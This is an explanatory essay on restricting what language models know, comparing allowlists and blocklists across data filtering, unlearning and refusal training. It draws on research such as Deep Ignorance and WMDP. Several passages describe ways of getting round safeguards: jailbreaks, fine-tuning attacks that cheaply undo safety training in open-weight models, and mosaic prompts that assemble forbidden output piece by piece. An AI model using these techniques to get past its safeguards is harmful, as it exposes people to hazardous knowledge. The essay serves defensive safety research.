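# Specifying what an AI model should keep rather than what it should remove

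## Allowlists, blocklists and the stages at which they apply

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, learn from enormous collections of text that cover far more than any single product needs, including some dangerous topics. A company building a medical assistant, for example, might want it to handle symptoms, drug doses and test results but have no knowledge of weapons. The company can list weapons topics and remove them, or list medical topics and keep only those.

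The list of weapons topics is a blocklist, which names what is forbidden and permits everything else by default. The list of medical topics is an allowlist, which names what is permitted and excludes everything else. The two can treat every listed item the same way, but they differ on items that neither list names.

Suppose a blocklist names anthrax and nerve agents, and an allowlist names diagnosis and treatment. Under either list, the model answers a question about a child's antibiotic dose and doesn't answer a request for a nerve agent recipe. A question about French contract law gets through the blocklist but not the allowlist, so the allowlist makes the model less useful without making it safer. A request for instructions to make a toxin that the developer had never heard of when it wrote the lists also gets through only the blocklist. The allowlist excludes both because neither is about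 medicine, so a developer can't get this protection without losing some usefulness.

Neither an allowlist nor a blocklist settles what to do with dual-use knowledge, which has both legitimate and harmful uses. One example is knowledge of viral vectors, which are viruses that researchers modify to carry genes into cells. In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) list viral vector research among emerging biological risks, but acknowledge that it greatly benefits gene therapy. A medical allowlist that includes gene therapy will also include viral vectors unless someone excludes them, so the company still has to decide whether to keep that knowledge.

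### The precedent in computer security

Designers of computer systems have faced the choice between allowlists and blocklists for decades. In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder set out eight design principles for protecting stored information in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. One of them, fail-safe defaults, reads "Base access decisions on permission rather than exclusion," an idea they credited to a suggestion by E. Glaser ten years earlier. Under this principle, a user has no access to a file until some condition grants it, and a mistake tends to cause a refusal that somebody notices. Another principle, least privilege, holds that every program and user should work with the smallest set of privileges the job requires. A medical assistant that knows medicine and little else would follow a similar principle.

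Ordinary office computers use both kinds of list. Sedgewick, Souppaya and Scarfone (2015), in *Guide to Application Whitelisting*, a handbook from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), contrast antivirus software, which blocks activity it recognises as bad and permits the rest, with application whitelisting, which permits programs that the organisation has approved and blocks the rest. One of their examples is a public kiosk where a web browser is the only program visitors can choose to run. They also describe a graylist, for items that nobody has judged yet. The system might ask the user about such an item, or alert an administrator to check it before anyone uses it. A graylist still needs a default, because the system has to either permit or block an item while it waits for a decision. An allowlist also needs staff to maintain it as the organisation's software changes.

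Much official writing has since replaced the handbook's terms, "whitelist" and "blacklist". According to an online guide from CodePath, NIST's 2025 digital identity guidelines define an allowlist as a documented list of specific elements that a policy decision allows. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre now writes "allow list" and "deny list".

The precedent carries over to language models only in part. Sedgewick and colleagues define their lists as lists of discrete entities, such as programs, email addresses or network ports, and a digital signature can establish whether a program is on the list. Knowledge isn't divided into discrete units, so a developer who wants to exclude "weapons knowledge" has to turn the phrase into something a computer can apply, such as a set of keywords, a collection of example documents or a classifier (a smaller model that sorts text into categories). The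 choice of test matters even for programs. The NIST handbook warns against approving files by name alone, because an attacker can give a malicious file the name of a harmless one. A keyword is probably about as crude a test for a document as a filename is for a program. A list for a language model can therefore go wrong in either the statement of what the developer wants or the sorting method that carries it out.

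### How training puts knowledge into a model

A language model is a very large mathematical function. Its weights, also called parameters, are adjustable numbers that hold everything the model has learned, but nobody can read a list of topics from them.

Training adjusts the weights in two main phases. During pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across a huge body of text. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained research models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens, without trying to make them competitive with other models of similar size. Fine-tuning is further training on a much smaller and more selective set of examples, which teaches the model to follow instructions, for example, or to refuse dangerous requests. Developers can run it in hours, but it tends to change the model less deeply. O'Brien and colleagues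 quote an earlier finding that fine-tuning typically adds a thin "wrapper" on top of abilities from pretraining and rarely alters the abilities themselves.

Unlearning is further training meant to remove knowledge from a finished model. It usually uses two collections of text. The forget set holds examples of the knowledge or skills the model should lose, and the retain set holds examples of what it should keep. For biology, Li and colleagues built the forget set from scientific papers related to bioweapons risk and used general encyclopedia text as the retain set.

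Researchers usually test whether any such method has worked with WMDP-Bio, the biology part of the benchmark that Li and colleagues published. Its multiple-choice questions cover knowledge close to the dangerous kind, because a public exam on how to build a bioweapon would itself be a hazard. One question asks which viral vectors transfer genes efficiently into both dividing and non-dividing cells, which a gene therapist ought to know. Each question has four options, so guessing scores 25% on average. A low score is more informative than a high one, because a model that scores near 25% probably lacks the knowledge to help a weapons maker, whereas a high-scoring model may still be unable to put the facts together into a working sequence of steps.

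### Passive and active scoping

Stephen Casper, an AI safety researcher who later co-led the *Deep Ignorance* work, applied the security distinction between allowlists and blocklists to language models in 2023. He wrote about scoping, which means limiting a model to the tasks or subjects of its intended use. Passive scoping, which he called a whitelisting strategy, makes a model generally incapable of anything except what its developer fine-tuned it to do. It can work by making the model forget other things or by never letting it learn them. Active scoping, which he called a blacklisting strategy, makes a model incapable of specific undesirable things. Casper was interested in scoping mainly because it might prevent failures that developers cannot anticipate. His criteria for a good scoping method included resistance to later fine-tuning.

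He classed training from scratch on strictly curated data as passive scoping, along with distillation, which means training a new model (the student) to imitate the outputs of an existing one (the teacher). He classed editing a model's internals to damage one particular ability as active scoping. He also separated three things a developer might want to remove: facts, such as the ingredients of a weapon; tendencies, such as dishonesty; and skills, such as writing certain kinds of code. Text about a fact is fairly easy to identify, but a tendency is spread thinly over everything people write, so it is hard to put on an allowlist or a blocklist.

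Later practice does not fully fit Casper's classification. He had in mind a curated collection holding only what the developer wants the model to learn. *Deep Ignorance* curates its data with a blocklist instead. O'Brien and colleagues checked every training document against a list of hazardous biology terms and kept those with too few listed terms, without further review. More than nine in ten documents were kept this way. The term "data curation" therefore doesn't specify whether documents are kept or removed by default, and anyone judging a developer's claim to have curated its data should ask what happened to the documents that no rule covered.

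### Text, knowledge and answers

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) sorts technical safeguards into five categories that follow the stages of a model's life: training data curation, training, evaluation, deployment and monitoring after deployment. Evaluation and monitoring check a model but do not themselves limit it. That leaves three things an allowlist or blocklist can restrict: the text in the training data, the knowledge in the weights and the answers users receive.

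The stages at which a medical company can apply an allowlist depend on how it gets its model. If it pretrains its own, it can choose the training documents, but few companies do this. If it starts from a finished model, it has to work from the existing weights, either by unlearning or by distilling the model into a new one. If it only rents access to a model on another firm's servers, it may be able to control only the answers, by instructing the model to discuss nothing but medicine or by adding a filter.

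A restriction at one of these stages does not guarantee a restriction at the others. A model that refuses to discuss nerve agents may still contain the knowledge, and a jailbreak, a prompt written to get around refusals, can bring it out. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), sophisticated attackers given ten attempts still got past safeguards about half the time. Li and colleagues therefore argue for changing the weights, since a jailbroken model cannot reveal knowledge that has been removed. But a model can also use information supplied in its prompt. When O'Brien and colleagues gave models trained on filtered text a passage containing the answer, the models answered questions on hazardous biology well. An assistant with a search tool can find such passages itself, so filtering its training text leaves a gap that only controls on its inputs or answers can fill.

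### Who holds the weights

A safeguard can help a lot or very little, depending on who holds the model's weights. In a closed deployment, the developer keeps the weights on its own servers, and users reach the model through an interface. The developer can screen inputs and outputs, monitor for abuse, and withdraw or repair the model if something gets past these checks.

A developer can also apply different lists to different people. Li and colleagues suggest serving an unlearned model to the general public and the unrestricted original to approved users such as virology researchers. For filtered models, O'Brien and colleagues suggest a database of dual-use material that only trusted users can switch on. Either arrangement eases the dual-use problem because the developer no longer has to give everyone the same access.

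An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download and alter. Its developer cannot monitor how people use it or recall the copies, and whoever runs a copy can delete any filters around it. Changes to the weights are vulnerable to a relearning attack, in which someone fine-tunes a safeguarded model on hazardous material to restore the removed ability. Safety behaviour that came from fine-tuning is weaker still. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) reviews work in which one team undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, for under $200 of computing, and another achieved a similar reversal with roughly a hundred examples. A third team removed protections from a closed model through the fine-tuning service that its developer sold, although that developer could close the service.

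For open-weight models, the stage at which a list applies may matter more than whether it is an allowlist or a blocklist. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes curating training data as the current state of the art for making models that stay benign when modified. It also says that advanced open-weight models are only several months behind the best proprietary ones, so a hazard that first appears in a model available only through an interface may soon appear in an open-weight model.

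### The methods, stage by stage

The table groups the main methods by what the list governs and what happens to unlisted items. Biological sequence models, in the first row, learn from DNA or protein sequences instead of prose.

| What the list governs | Blocklist: unlisted items stay | Allowlist: unlisted items go |
|---|---|---|
| Text in the training data | Data filtering: remove flagged documents or tokens before training; for biological sequence models, remove virus data | Approved corpus: train only on material that met a stated rule for inclusion |
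| Knowledge in the weights | Unlearning with a forget set of hazardous material | Exclusive unlearning: erase everything outside a retain set; distillation of the wanted behaviour into a new model |
| Answers given to users | Refusal training and filters aimed at listed hazards | Restriction to listed tasks, by instructions, fine-tuning or a relevance check |

The rows group methods by their purpose rather than by the part of the system they change. Refusal training, for instance, changes the weights, but its purpose is to control how the model answers, and the underlying knowledge may remain in the model.

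Few of the methods in the table are purely allowlists or purely blocklists. Data filtering is close to a pure blocklist, but for some of the data in *Deep Ignorance*, a classifier reviewed the documents that the keyword list had caught. Training that classifier required examples of text to keep as well as text to remove, so O'Brien and colleagues used 198,184 examples that included harmless biology, general text and hazardous documents.

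Unlearning mixes the two kinds of list in its arithmetic. The method of Li and colleagues adjusts the weights so as to make a single quantity, the loss, as small as possible:

L = L_forget + α · L_retain

The first term shrinks as the model's internal response to the forget set approaches a novice's. The second grows as its response to the retain set drifts from the original, and the number α sets how much that drift counts. Without the retain term, nothing in the formula would stop training from wrecking the model.

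Allowlist methods can still require examples of what to reject. In *Reducing the Scope of Language Models*, Yunis, Huo and colleagues (2024) aim to make models answer requests for listed tasks and refuse all others. Their training methods start from a set of requests to accept and a set to reject, by default 2,048 of each, so somebody has to choose examples of unwanted requests, which an allowlist was supposed to make unnecessary. In *Exclusive Unlearning*, Sasaki, Nakayama and colleagues (2026) come closer to a pure allowlist by specifying only what to retain. Their main example, too, is a medical assistant. For everything else, they have the model generate text and train it to lose whatever ability that text reflects, so nobody has to compile a forget set. They acknowledge that this suits a product with a clearly defined job better than a general-purpose model.

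A method that uses examples of both what to keep and what to remove is still either an allowlist or a blocklist, depending on what it does with an input that resembles neither. In a file system, a programmer writes that default into the code. In a neural network, the default depends on how training generalises from the examples, and it can block too much or too little. When Li and colleagues made a model unlearn hazardous biology, it also lost introductory virology, which they had wanted to keep. Yunis and colleagues saw the reverse when they relied on written instructions alone. They told a model to answer only a few listed kinds of task and refuse everything else, but in one test it refused only about 42% of requests from a broad group of unlisted tasks.

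## Deciding what happens to hazards nobody listed

The main argument for accepting an allowlist's costs concerns hazards that nobody has thought of yet. It runs as follows:

1. Some hazards are unknown when a developer writes its list.
2. A blocklist permits those hazards.
3. An allowlist excludes them, unless they happen to fall inside the approved scope.
4. An allowlist therefore leaves fewer hazards than a blocklist does.

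Every list probably has gaps, for different reasons. Sometimes nobody knows of the hazard. Sometimes a few people know and keep quiet, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that some areas of dual-use biology are unsuitable for a public benchmark like theirs. A hazard can also be public but missing because the list is out of date. O'Brien and colleagues built the blocklist for a 2025 study using terms from papers that Li and colleagues had gathered by early 2024, and they did not address what a real product should exclude.

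A hazard unknown to everyone may do little harm at first, since no training document describes it and no attacker thinks to ask about it. But copies of an open-weight model stay in use after somebody discovers the hazard, and a capable model might help with the discovery. Li and colleagues expect AI to increase biological threats both by giving more people access to known ones and by opening up new areas of biology. A blocklist of known threats mostly addresses the first of these.

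As written, a blocklist permits any hazard it doesn't name. But filters rarely follow a list exactly, and a crude filter also removes a good deal that nobody listed. An allowlist excludes unlisted hazards except those inside the approved scope, and that exception may be small or very large, depending on the product.

Even if all three premises hold, the conclusion doesn't quite follow, because an allowlist can exclude nearly every unknown hazard and still admit known ones that a blocklist would have removed. A medical allowlist, for example, might include viral vectors. Which list leaves fewer hazards depends on whether the unknown hazards that only the allowlist excludes outnumber the known ones that only the blocklist removes.

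### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose there are 100 hazards in the world and the developer knows of 80. For a blocklist,

share of hazards left = 1 − kr

where k is the share of hazards that the developer knows and r is the share of those that its filter catches. With k = 0.8 and r = 0.95, the filter removes 76 hazards and leaves 24. Four of these are known hazards that the filter missed, and the other 20 were never on the list. A perfect filter (r = 1) would still leave those 20.

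For an allowlist,

share of hazards left = a + (1 − a)e

where a is the share of hazards inside the approved scope and e is the leakage, meaning the share of hazards outside the scope that get in anyway. Let e be 0.01. If the scope is narrow and contains 6% of all hazards, the allowlist leaves about 7%, far fewer than the blocklist. If the scope is broad and contains 30% of them, the allowlist leaves about 31% and does worse than the blocklist. The two break even when a = (1 − kr − e)/(1 − e), which is about 0.23 here.

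The table splits the hazards that remain into known and unknown ones, assuming that the approved scope contains the same share of each.

| Safeguard | Known hazards left (of 80) | Unknown hazards left (of 20) | Total left (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocklist | 4 | 20 | 24 |
| Allowlist with a narrow scope (a = 0.06) | 6 | 1 | 7 |
| Allowlist with a broad scope (a = 0.30) | 25 | 6 | 31 |
| Broad allowlist and blocklist together | 1 | 6 | 7 |

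The broad allowlist does worse than the blocklist only because of the known hazards inside its scope. It leaves 6 of the 20 unknown hazards, all of which the blocklist misses. A developer whose product needs a broad scope can use both lists, applying the blocklist to whatever the allowlist admits. If the blocklist again catches 95% of the known hazards, the combination leaves about 7 hazards in total, as few as the narrow allowlist leaves on its own.

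These results are only as accurate as the inputs, and k is the hardest input to estimate because it depends on how many hazards nobody knows about. Researchers can approximate k by hiding some known hazards from whoever writes the list and testing for them afterwards.

The assumed leakage of 1% is also optimistic for some methods. In one test by Yunis and colleagues, written instructions alone had a leakage of about 58%. That test measured unlisted tasks in general, not hazards, but at e = 0.58 even the narrow allowlist would leave about 61% of hazards. An allowlist with a badly enforced default can easily leave more hazards than a well-enforced blocklist.

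The formulas also count every hazard equally, but one unknown hazard that could kill millions matters more than several known ones that could not. The formulas also don't show whether the deadlier hazards are more or less likely than the others to be missing from the list.

### What a broad blocklist removes by accident

The blocklist formula assumes that every unlisted hazard stays. Let u be the share of unlisted hazards that a filter removes by accident. The share left is then

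1 − kr − (1 − k)u

If the filter in the example happened to catch half of the unlisted hazards, it would leave 14% of all hazards instead of 24%, and the break-even scope for an allowlist would fall from 0.23 to about 0.13. The filter would have to catch about 85% of the unlisted hazards to match the narrow allowlist.

A filter like the one in *Deep Ignorance* will almost certainly remove some material on unlisted hazards by accident. O'Brien and colleagues used a language model to extract scientific keywords from 15,231 papers on the target subject, producing a blocklist of 6,178 terms. The filter flags any document that contains at least two of them. In tests on labelled documents, it caught about 98% of those on the target subject, but only 44% to 58% of the documents it flagged were on that subject, depending on the test set. The terms include "bioinformatics" and "cell-free protein synthesis",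 which are common in ordinary research. A document about a newly discovered biological hazard could easily contain two such terms and be flagged. How often that would happen is unknown, because the tests covered only the target subject.

Engineers normally treat these false alarms as a defect and try to reduce them, which probably reduces u as well. In the later phase of training, when the data contain more scientific text, the keyword list alone would have removed 9.36% of documents. The classifier that reviewed the flagged documents cut this to 4.96%. It screened only for the target subject, so it was not designed to remove documents about other dangers. A developer that makes a blocklist more precise may therefore unknowingly lose protection against hazards it did not list.

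Some newer methods can tolerate missing labels. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) discusses a group of them that steer what a model learns from labelled harmful text into a chosen part of the weights, which the developer can later delete. What the model learns from unlabelled harmful text tends to end up in the same part, a property called absorption. The paper reports that one such method still worked when developers had identified only half of the harmful samples, a level at which ordinary filtering fails. *DETER* (2026) instead trains against the unwanted subject during pretraining, and acknowledges that this can counteract missed documents only if the effect generalises beyond the documents used for suppression.

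In the worked example's terms, these methods mainly raise r, because the missed documents concern a listed subject. They would raise u only for an unlisted hazard that resembled a listed one. A new respiratory virus might qualify, but something from a different branch of science probably would not.

### Mirror bacteria as a test case

Many biological molecules can exist in two forms that mirror each other, like a left and a right hand. Life on Earth uses only right-handed DNA and builds its proteins from left-handed amino acids (Stanford University, 2024). A mirror bacterium would be made entirely of molecules with the opposite handedness. None exists yet, but Glickstein (2026), in *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life*, estimates that scientists might be able to create mirror life in 10 to 30 years.

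The danger became widely known in December 2024, when Adamala, Agashe and colleagues argued against building mirror organisms in *Confronting risks of mirror life* (2024), warning of untreatable infections and irreversible damage to ecosystems. Two of the 38 authors later wrote in Think Global Health that some of the group had spent years working toward the technology. According to another author, Kevin Esvelt, everyone behind the warning and its 299-page technical report had at first doubted that mirror bacteria could flourish in the wild, so the specialists best placed to list this hazard did not initially believe it was one.

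A blocklist written before the December 2024 warning about mirror organisms would probably not have named them. In March 2024, Li and colleagues described a biosecurity threat model focused on agents able to spread through a population, such as influenza and smallpox. The areas they named included historical bioweapons, enhanced pathogens, viral vectors and the reconstruction of viruses, but not mirror organisms. Esvelt was an author of both this work and the December warning, so even well-informed authors left mirror organisms off their list.

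The keyword filter might have helped a little by accidentally removing some articles on mirror bacteria. O'Brien and colleagues' blocklist includes "complement activation" and "neutrophil degranulation", two terms about the immune system. An article on how mirror bacteria could evade immunity might well contain two such terms, which would have been enough for the filter to remove it. But a chemistry paper on making mirror-image molecules could easily have passed.

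Whether an allowlist would have done better depends on its scope. An assistant restricted to symptoms, drug doses and test results doesn't need synthetic biology, so its list would have excluded nearly everything relevant even if nobody had heard of the danger. But an allowlist for a drug discovery model would have included the chemistry of mirror peptides. Enzymes in the body quickly break down natural peptides, which are short chains of amino acids, but not their mirror versions. Researchers are therefore exploring mirror peptides as longer-lasting medicines, according to the American Society for Microbiology's *Mirror Bacteria*. Before December 2024, the list's author would have had little reason to exclude this chemistry.

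The same medical promise still makes the boundary difficult to draw. *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (Ireland, 2026) reports that preventing the creation of mirror life is proving harder than one might think, partly because the idea grew out of research on mirror molecules that could lead to better drugs. A developer can add "mirror bacteria" to a blocklist in a minute, but deciding which parts of mirror-image chemistry also belong there would take much longer.

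### Inferring what the training data leave out

A model might infer a hazard from training data that looks harmless, which counts against listing what to keep as well as listing what to remove. The comparison so far has considered only whether the hazard itself is in the data.

Before the warning about mirror bacteria became public, Esvelt (2025), in *Foundation models may exhibit staged progression in novel CBRN threat disclosure*, asked twelve people with graduate training in biology to predict what would happen if someone released a mirror version of the common bacterium *E. coli*. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.) Each had one hour. Ten could use web search and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.5, and two could use only web search. Esvelt then had Sonnet grade the answers out of 100 against a rubric based on the unpublished technical report.

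Participants with Sonnet averaged 28.5 and those without it averaged 43.5, a difference that was not statistically significant. A 2010 magazine article about mirror microbes scored 36 by itself. Sonnet's most common mistake was the claim that mirror *E. coli* could not grow for lack of suitable food, and participants largely accepted it. They overlooked nutrients that have no handedness, such as glycerol, which the bacterium could eat.

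Esvelt, who knew the report's conclusions, then questioned the models himself. He tried not to reveal anything and mostly asked for examples and reappraisals. Sonnet's summary of that conversation scored about 80, while Haiku 3.5, a smaller model, scored 5. Sonnet could evidently reach much of the report's reasoning from ordinary microbiology, immunology and ecology when someone steered it well. A blocklist of known weapons topics or an allowlist for general biology would have left most of that material in place.

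This involved a single threat and a very small group, and Esvelt could not rule out that his questions contained hints. But both models date from 2024, and much stronger ones have followed. He suggested that later models might reveal a new threat to experts who did not suspect it, and eventually to people with no expertise. Mirror bacteria are no longer much use for checking this, because models trained after the warning may have learned of the danger from their training data.

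Sonnet did its reasoning in a conversation, where a developer could at least have monitored it. *Connecting the Dots* (Treutlein et al., 2024) tested whether a model could infer a censored fact during training. The researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on distances between known cities and an unnamed place called "City 50337". No training example identified the place, and all the known cities were at least 2,000 kilometres from it. When later asked which city it was, the models gave the right name 56% of the time on average across five hidden cities, which included Paris and Tokyo. They wrote out no reasoning and had none of the distances in their prompts.

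In another test, each training example recorded a single flip of a biased coin. It takes at least 122 flips to distinguish, with 90% confidence, a coin that lands heads 70% of the time from one that lands heads 80% of the time. The models' estimates still differed consistently between the two coins. A filter that examines one document at a time would find nothing to remove in such data, because no single flip reveals the bias.

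Inferring the identity of a hidden city is much simpler than inferring how to make a weapon. Treutlein and colleagues gave the models thousands of relevant examples for each city, and the results were unreliable when the hidden pattern was more complex. The researchers thought models of the time were unlikely to show this ability in situations relevant to safety. But GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks used to compare them, so the ability may grow with scale.

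Later work has not settled how much this matters in practice. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) studies models' related ability to use facts from earlier training to make inferences about later examples. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* still lists as an open question whether unsafe abilities can emerge from benign data that passed a filter. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the relationship between training data and emergent abilities as not yet fully understood.

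*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) notes that early language models sometimes gained knowledge that seemed absent from their training data. It also reports that unwanted passages often appear inside otherwise harmless documents, so a model that seems to have inferred a fact may have read it in a passage nobody checked. That would be a failure of the sorting method, which a developer can fix more easily than it can prevent inference.

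### Combining permitted answers

A user can also combine harmless answers into something harmful. *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) calls this attack a mosaic prompt. The user requests each part in a separate conversation and puts the parts together afterwards. Harmful software, for instance, may consist of functions that each have innocent uses. A filter that checks one answer at a time has no access to the other parts or the plan that connects them.

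They also consider an extreme allowlist that permits only two answers. If the model can follow instructions for encoding text, a user can treat one answer as 0 and the other as 1, then extract a forbidden text one bit at a time. This works only if the model can produce the forbidden text, so removing the knowledge from the training data or weights would defeat it. Removal does much less against an ordinary mosaic prompt, since the model needs to know only the harmless parts.

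Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that the attack has limits. The user has to know what to ask for and how the parts fit together, which is sometimes the difficult part. A model that can output the alphabet can supply the letters of any dangerous document, but that helps only someone who already has the document. If the set of approved inputs and outputs were small enough, a developer could in principle check every combination, but there would usually be too many for this to be practical. Glukhov and colleagues recommend treating this as a security problem, with access controls and user monitoring, which a developer can apply only while it controls the deployment.

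Both kinds of list are weaker against hazards that combine several pieces of ordinary science, though probably not equally. In another invented example, a hazard requires three such pieces. A blocklist removes a tenth of ordinary science by accident, and a narrow allowlist keeps only a fifth of it. If the pieces were independent, the chance that all three remain would be 0.9³, or about 73%, with the blocklist and 0.2³, or 0.8%, with the allowlist. The real gap is probably smaller, because the pieces of one hazard tend to come from neighbouring subjects, so an allowlist that includes one is more likely to include the others. An attacker can also look up a missing piece in a textbook, in which case the allowlist only slows the attacker down.

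## Removing listed material from a language model's training data

Data filtering applies a blocklist to the training data before training begins. Anyone who later wants the missing knowledge has to add it to the model, which should be harder than drawing out knowledge the model already contains.

The work usually runs in this order:

1. Define the target, meaning the subject that the model should not learn.
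2. Label examples of text inside and outside the target.
3. Train a classifier on those examples, so that it can give every document a score.
4. Set a threshold, the score above which a document counts as hazardous.
5. Filter the training data.
6. Train one model on the filtered data and, for comparison, another on the unfiltered data.
7. Test both models on the hazardous subject and on other subjects.

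In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien and colleagues filtered biology related to bioweapons from training data. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (2025), Chen, Tucker and colleagues described an attempt at Anthropic to remove text on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Neil Rathi and Alec Radford then tried a finer method in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removing single tokens and leaving the rest of the document in place.

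### Defining the target and labelling examples

Researchers often use an existing test to decide what to remove. O'Brien and colleagues chose the subjects covered by WMDP-Bio, which makes the result easy to score. Researchers can tell from a low score that the filter removed those subjects, but not whether they were the right ones to remove. Chen and colleagues instead used a set of written rules, which they called a constitution, to define which content counts as harmful.

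Rathi and Radford chose medicine as the subject to remove and biology as the neighbouring one to keep. Medicine isn't dangerous, and the medical company in the earlier examples would want to keep it. They picked it because they couldn't afford to train models large enough to show any dangerous ability, whereas medical exam questions can test even a fairly small model.

Labelled examples are harder to obtain than a definition. Chen and colleagues had none, so they used a language model to write them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced harmless documents by answering ordinary chemistry and biology questions, and a version of it trained only to be helpful produced harmful ones by answering questions from the WMDP benchmark.

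They then compared six ways of spotting harmful text. The cheapest searched for the names of dangerous items. A more elaborate one used a "canary" model specialised in harmful material, and flagged any document that the canary predicted much better than an ordinary model did. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with the rules in its prompt, did best on the artificial documents, followed closely by a much smaller model that the team had fine-tuned on labelled examples. Running Sonnet over a whole training corpus would have cost too much, so the team used the small model for that.

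The ranking didn't hold on real data. When Chen and colleagues added Sonnet as a second step after the small classifier, the model trained on the resulting data did slightly better on the weapons questions than one trained without any filter. They suspect that real web documents differ too much from the artificial ones. A developer who tests classifiers only on artificial examples could easily choose the wrong one, and would need a full training run to find out.

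### Setting the threshold

A classifier scores each document, and the filter flags those that score above a chosen threshold. Recall is the share of hazardous documents that the filter flags, and precision is the share of flagged documents that are hazardous. Lowering the threshold raises recall and usually lowers precision.

Suppose a corpus holds a million documents, of which 10,000 are hazardous. With invented but plausible figures, two thresholds might compare like this:

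| | High threshold | Low threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 80% | 98% |
| Precision | 90% | 50% |
| Hazardous documents missed | 2,000 | 200 |
| Harmless documents removed | about 900 | 9,800 |
| F1 score | 0.85 | 0.66 |

F1 is a common way to combine the two measures in one number:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The high threshold has a higher F1 score, but it lets through ten times as many hazardous documents as the low one. F1 gives precision and recall equal weight, which a developer worried about weapons probably shouldn't do. The low threshold also removes less harmless material than one might expect from its precision, only about 1% of all harmless documents. Most of these will come from neighbouring subjects such as ordinary virology, so the loss will mainly affect people who work in those subjects.

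Recall also measures the share of documents caught rather than the share of hazards removed, so if ten documents describe the same technique and the filter catches nine, recall is 90% but the technique is still in the data. Models differ in how much they learn from the one remaining document, and larger models tend to need fewer examples.

O'Brien and colleagues leaned towards removing too much. Chen and colleagues trained models at several thresholds and chose 0.939, where the weapons score fell without a significant drop elsewhere.

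Rathi and Radford simulated a worse filtering classifier by flipping some of its labels at random, and found that when errors were rare, even a small increase in them made filtering much less effective. They compensated by lowering the threshold for removal, accepting that the filter would remove more wanted text by mistake. An aggressive filter removes nearly all of the unwanted text but only part of the wanted text, and a large enough model can learn the wanted subjects from what remains. In their experiments, which used models of up to 521 million parameters, this brought the larger models closer to the goal of knowing little about medicine while keeping their general ability. It also made the models somewhat worse at everything, so a developer who wants a safe model but has a bad classifier must use more computing, accept a less capable model, or both.

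### Filtering and training in *Deep Ignorance*

*Deep Ignorance* starts with a keyword list because looking up words takes so little compute that it can be done for every document. The documents the list catches can then go to a classifier built on ModernBERT, a small, openly available model suited to sorting text.

Although the design has two stages, the main results come largely from the keyword list. During the main phase of pretraining, which used 500 billion tokens, the list alone removed 8.42% of documents. O'Brien and colleagues used the classifier only in the final phase of 50 billion tokens, and only for the weaker of their two filters. The stronger filter used only keywords in both phases.

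A model trained on less text will be worse at everything, so removing documents would make the comparison unfair. The team therefore repeated a little of the remaining text for the filtered models until every model had trained on the same amount. For the weaker filter, they also replaced removed documents with ones that the keyword list had flagged but the classifier had cleared, which kept the share of scientific text about the same. Chen and colleagues solved the problem of having less text by drawing their filtered set from a larger pool.

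The filtering run took about a day and a half on 80 Nvidia H100 processors. The team estimated that the classifier used 0.83% of the computing that went into training a model, so the cost of computing is a weak reason for a company that already pretrains its own models not to filter. The larger costs are the specialists who define the target and the training runs needed to check the result.

### What the filtered models lost

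O'Brien and colleagues trained their 6.9-billion-parameter models until the unfiltered one answered half of the WMDP-Bio questions correctly. Because models can guess some answers from the wording of the options, the team also used a version of the test in which the model rates each answer without seeing the others. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version. They scored well below the unfiltered model on ordinary multiple-choice questions, but above models that had received circuit breaking. Circuit breaking is further training that scrambles a model's internal processing of hazardous text.

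They found no overall drop in abilities outside biology on tests of 53 school and professional subjects, common-sense reasoning, and reading comprehension. These results are good evidence against broad damage, but the tests would not reveal the loss of a more specialised ability. The team acknowledge that removing so much text could change a model in ways that standard tests miss. The result may also not hold for a far more capable model, such as one that can carry out days of laboratory planning.

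The effect at Anthropic was smaller. Chen and colleagues reported that accuracy on the weapons questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, where guessing scores 25%. They describe this as a 33% reduction, because the model's margin over guessing shrank by a third:

(33.7 − 30.8) / (33.7 − 25) ≈ 0.33

Scores for general knowledge, code, prose, and ordinary chemistry and biology did not drop significantly. Mathematics results were noisier, better at some thresholds and worse at others.

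Both ways of putting the result are correct, but the result is little evidence about a powerful model, because the unfiltered model knew so little about the subject that there was hardly anything to remove. The team also used the weapons questions to choose among filters and thresholds and then reported the score on those same questions, which probably makes the chosen filter look slightly better than it is. They did not test whether fine-tuning would bring the knowledge back.

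### Relearning after filtering

The main reason to filter an open-weight model's training data is to make the model resist relearning the removed material. O'Brien and colleagues attacked their models by fine-tuning them on 305 million tokens of scientific text about the target. The attack took about 10,000 steps, each adjusting the weights after a small batch of text, and ran for around 17 hours on two processors. The filtered models resisted throughout. In earlier work, safeguards added after pretraining had typically failed within a few hundred steps.

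An attacker can undo some safeguards without using hazardous text. When the team fine-tuned their models on ordinary Wikipedia articles, circuit breaking soon stopped working, but the filtered models knew no more about the target than before. Honest users could also remove the protection without noticing, for example when a hospital adapts an open-weight model to its own records.

O'Brien and colleagues say that 10,000 steps is not a lot of computing. Anyone equipped to run a hundred steps can run several thousand more for very little money. They think good training text would be harder to get, and mention that the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make. But that sum includes writing the exam questions, which an attacker doesn't need. Where the missing material is easy to find, filtering may delay an attacker only briefly. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data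 Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) spent about $80 on computing to restore what filtering had removed from protein models.

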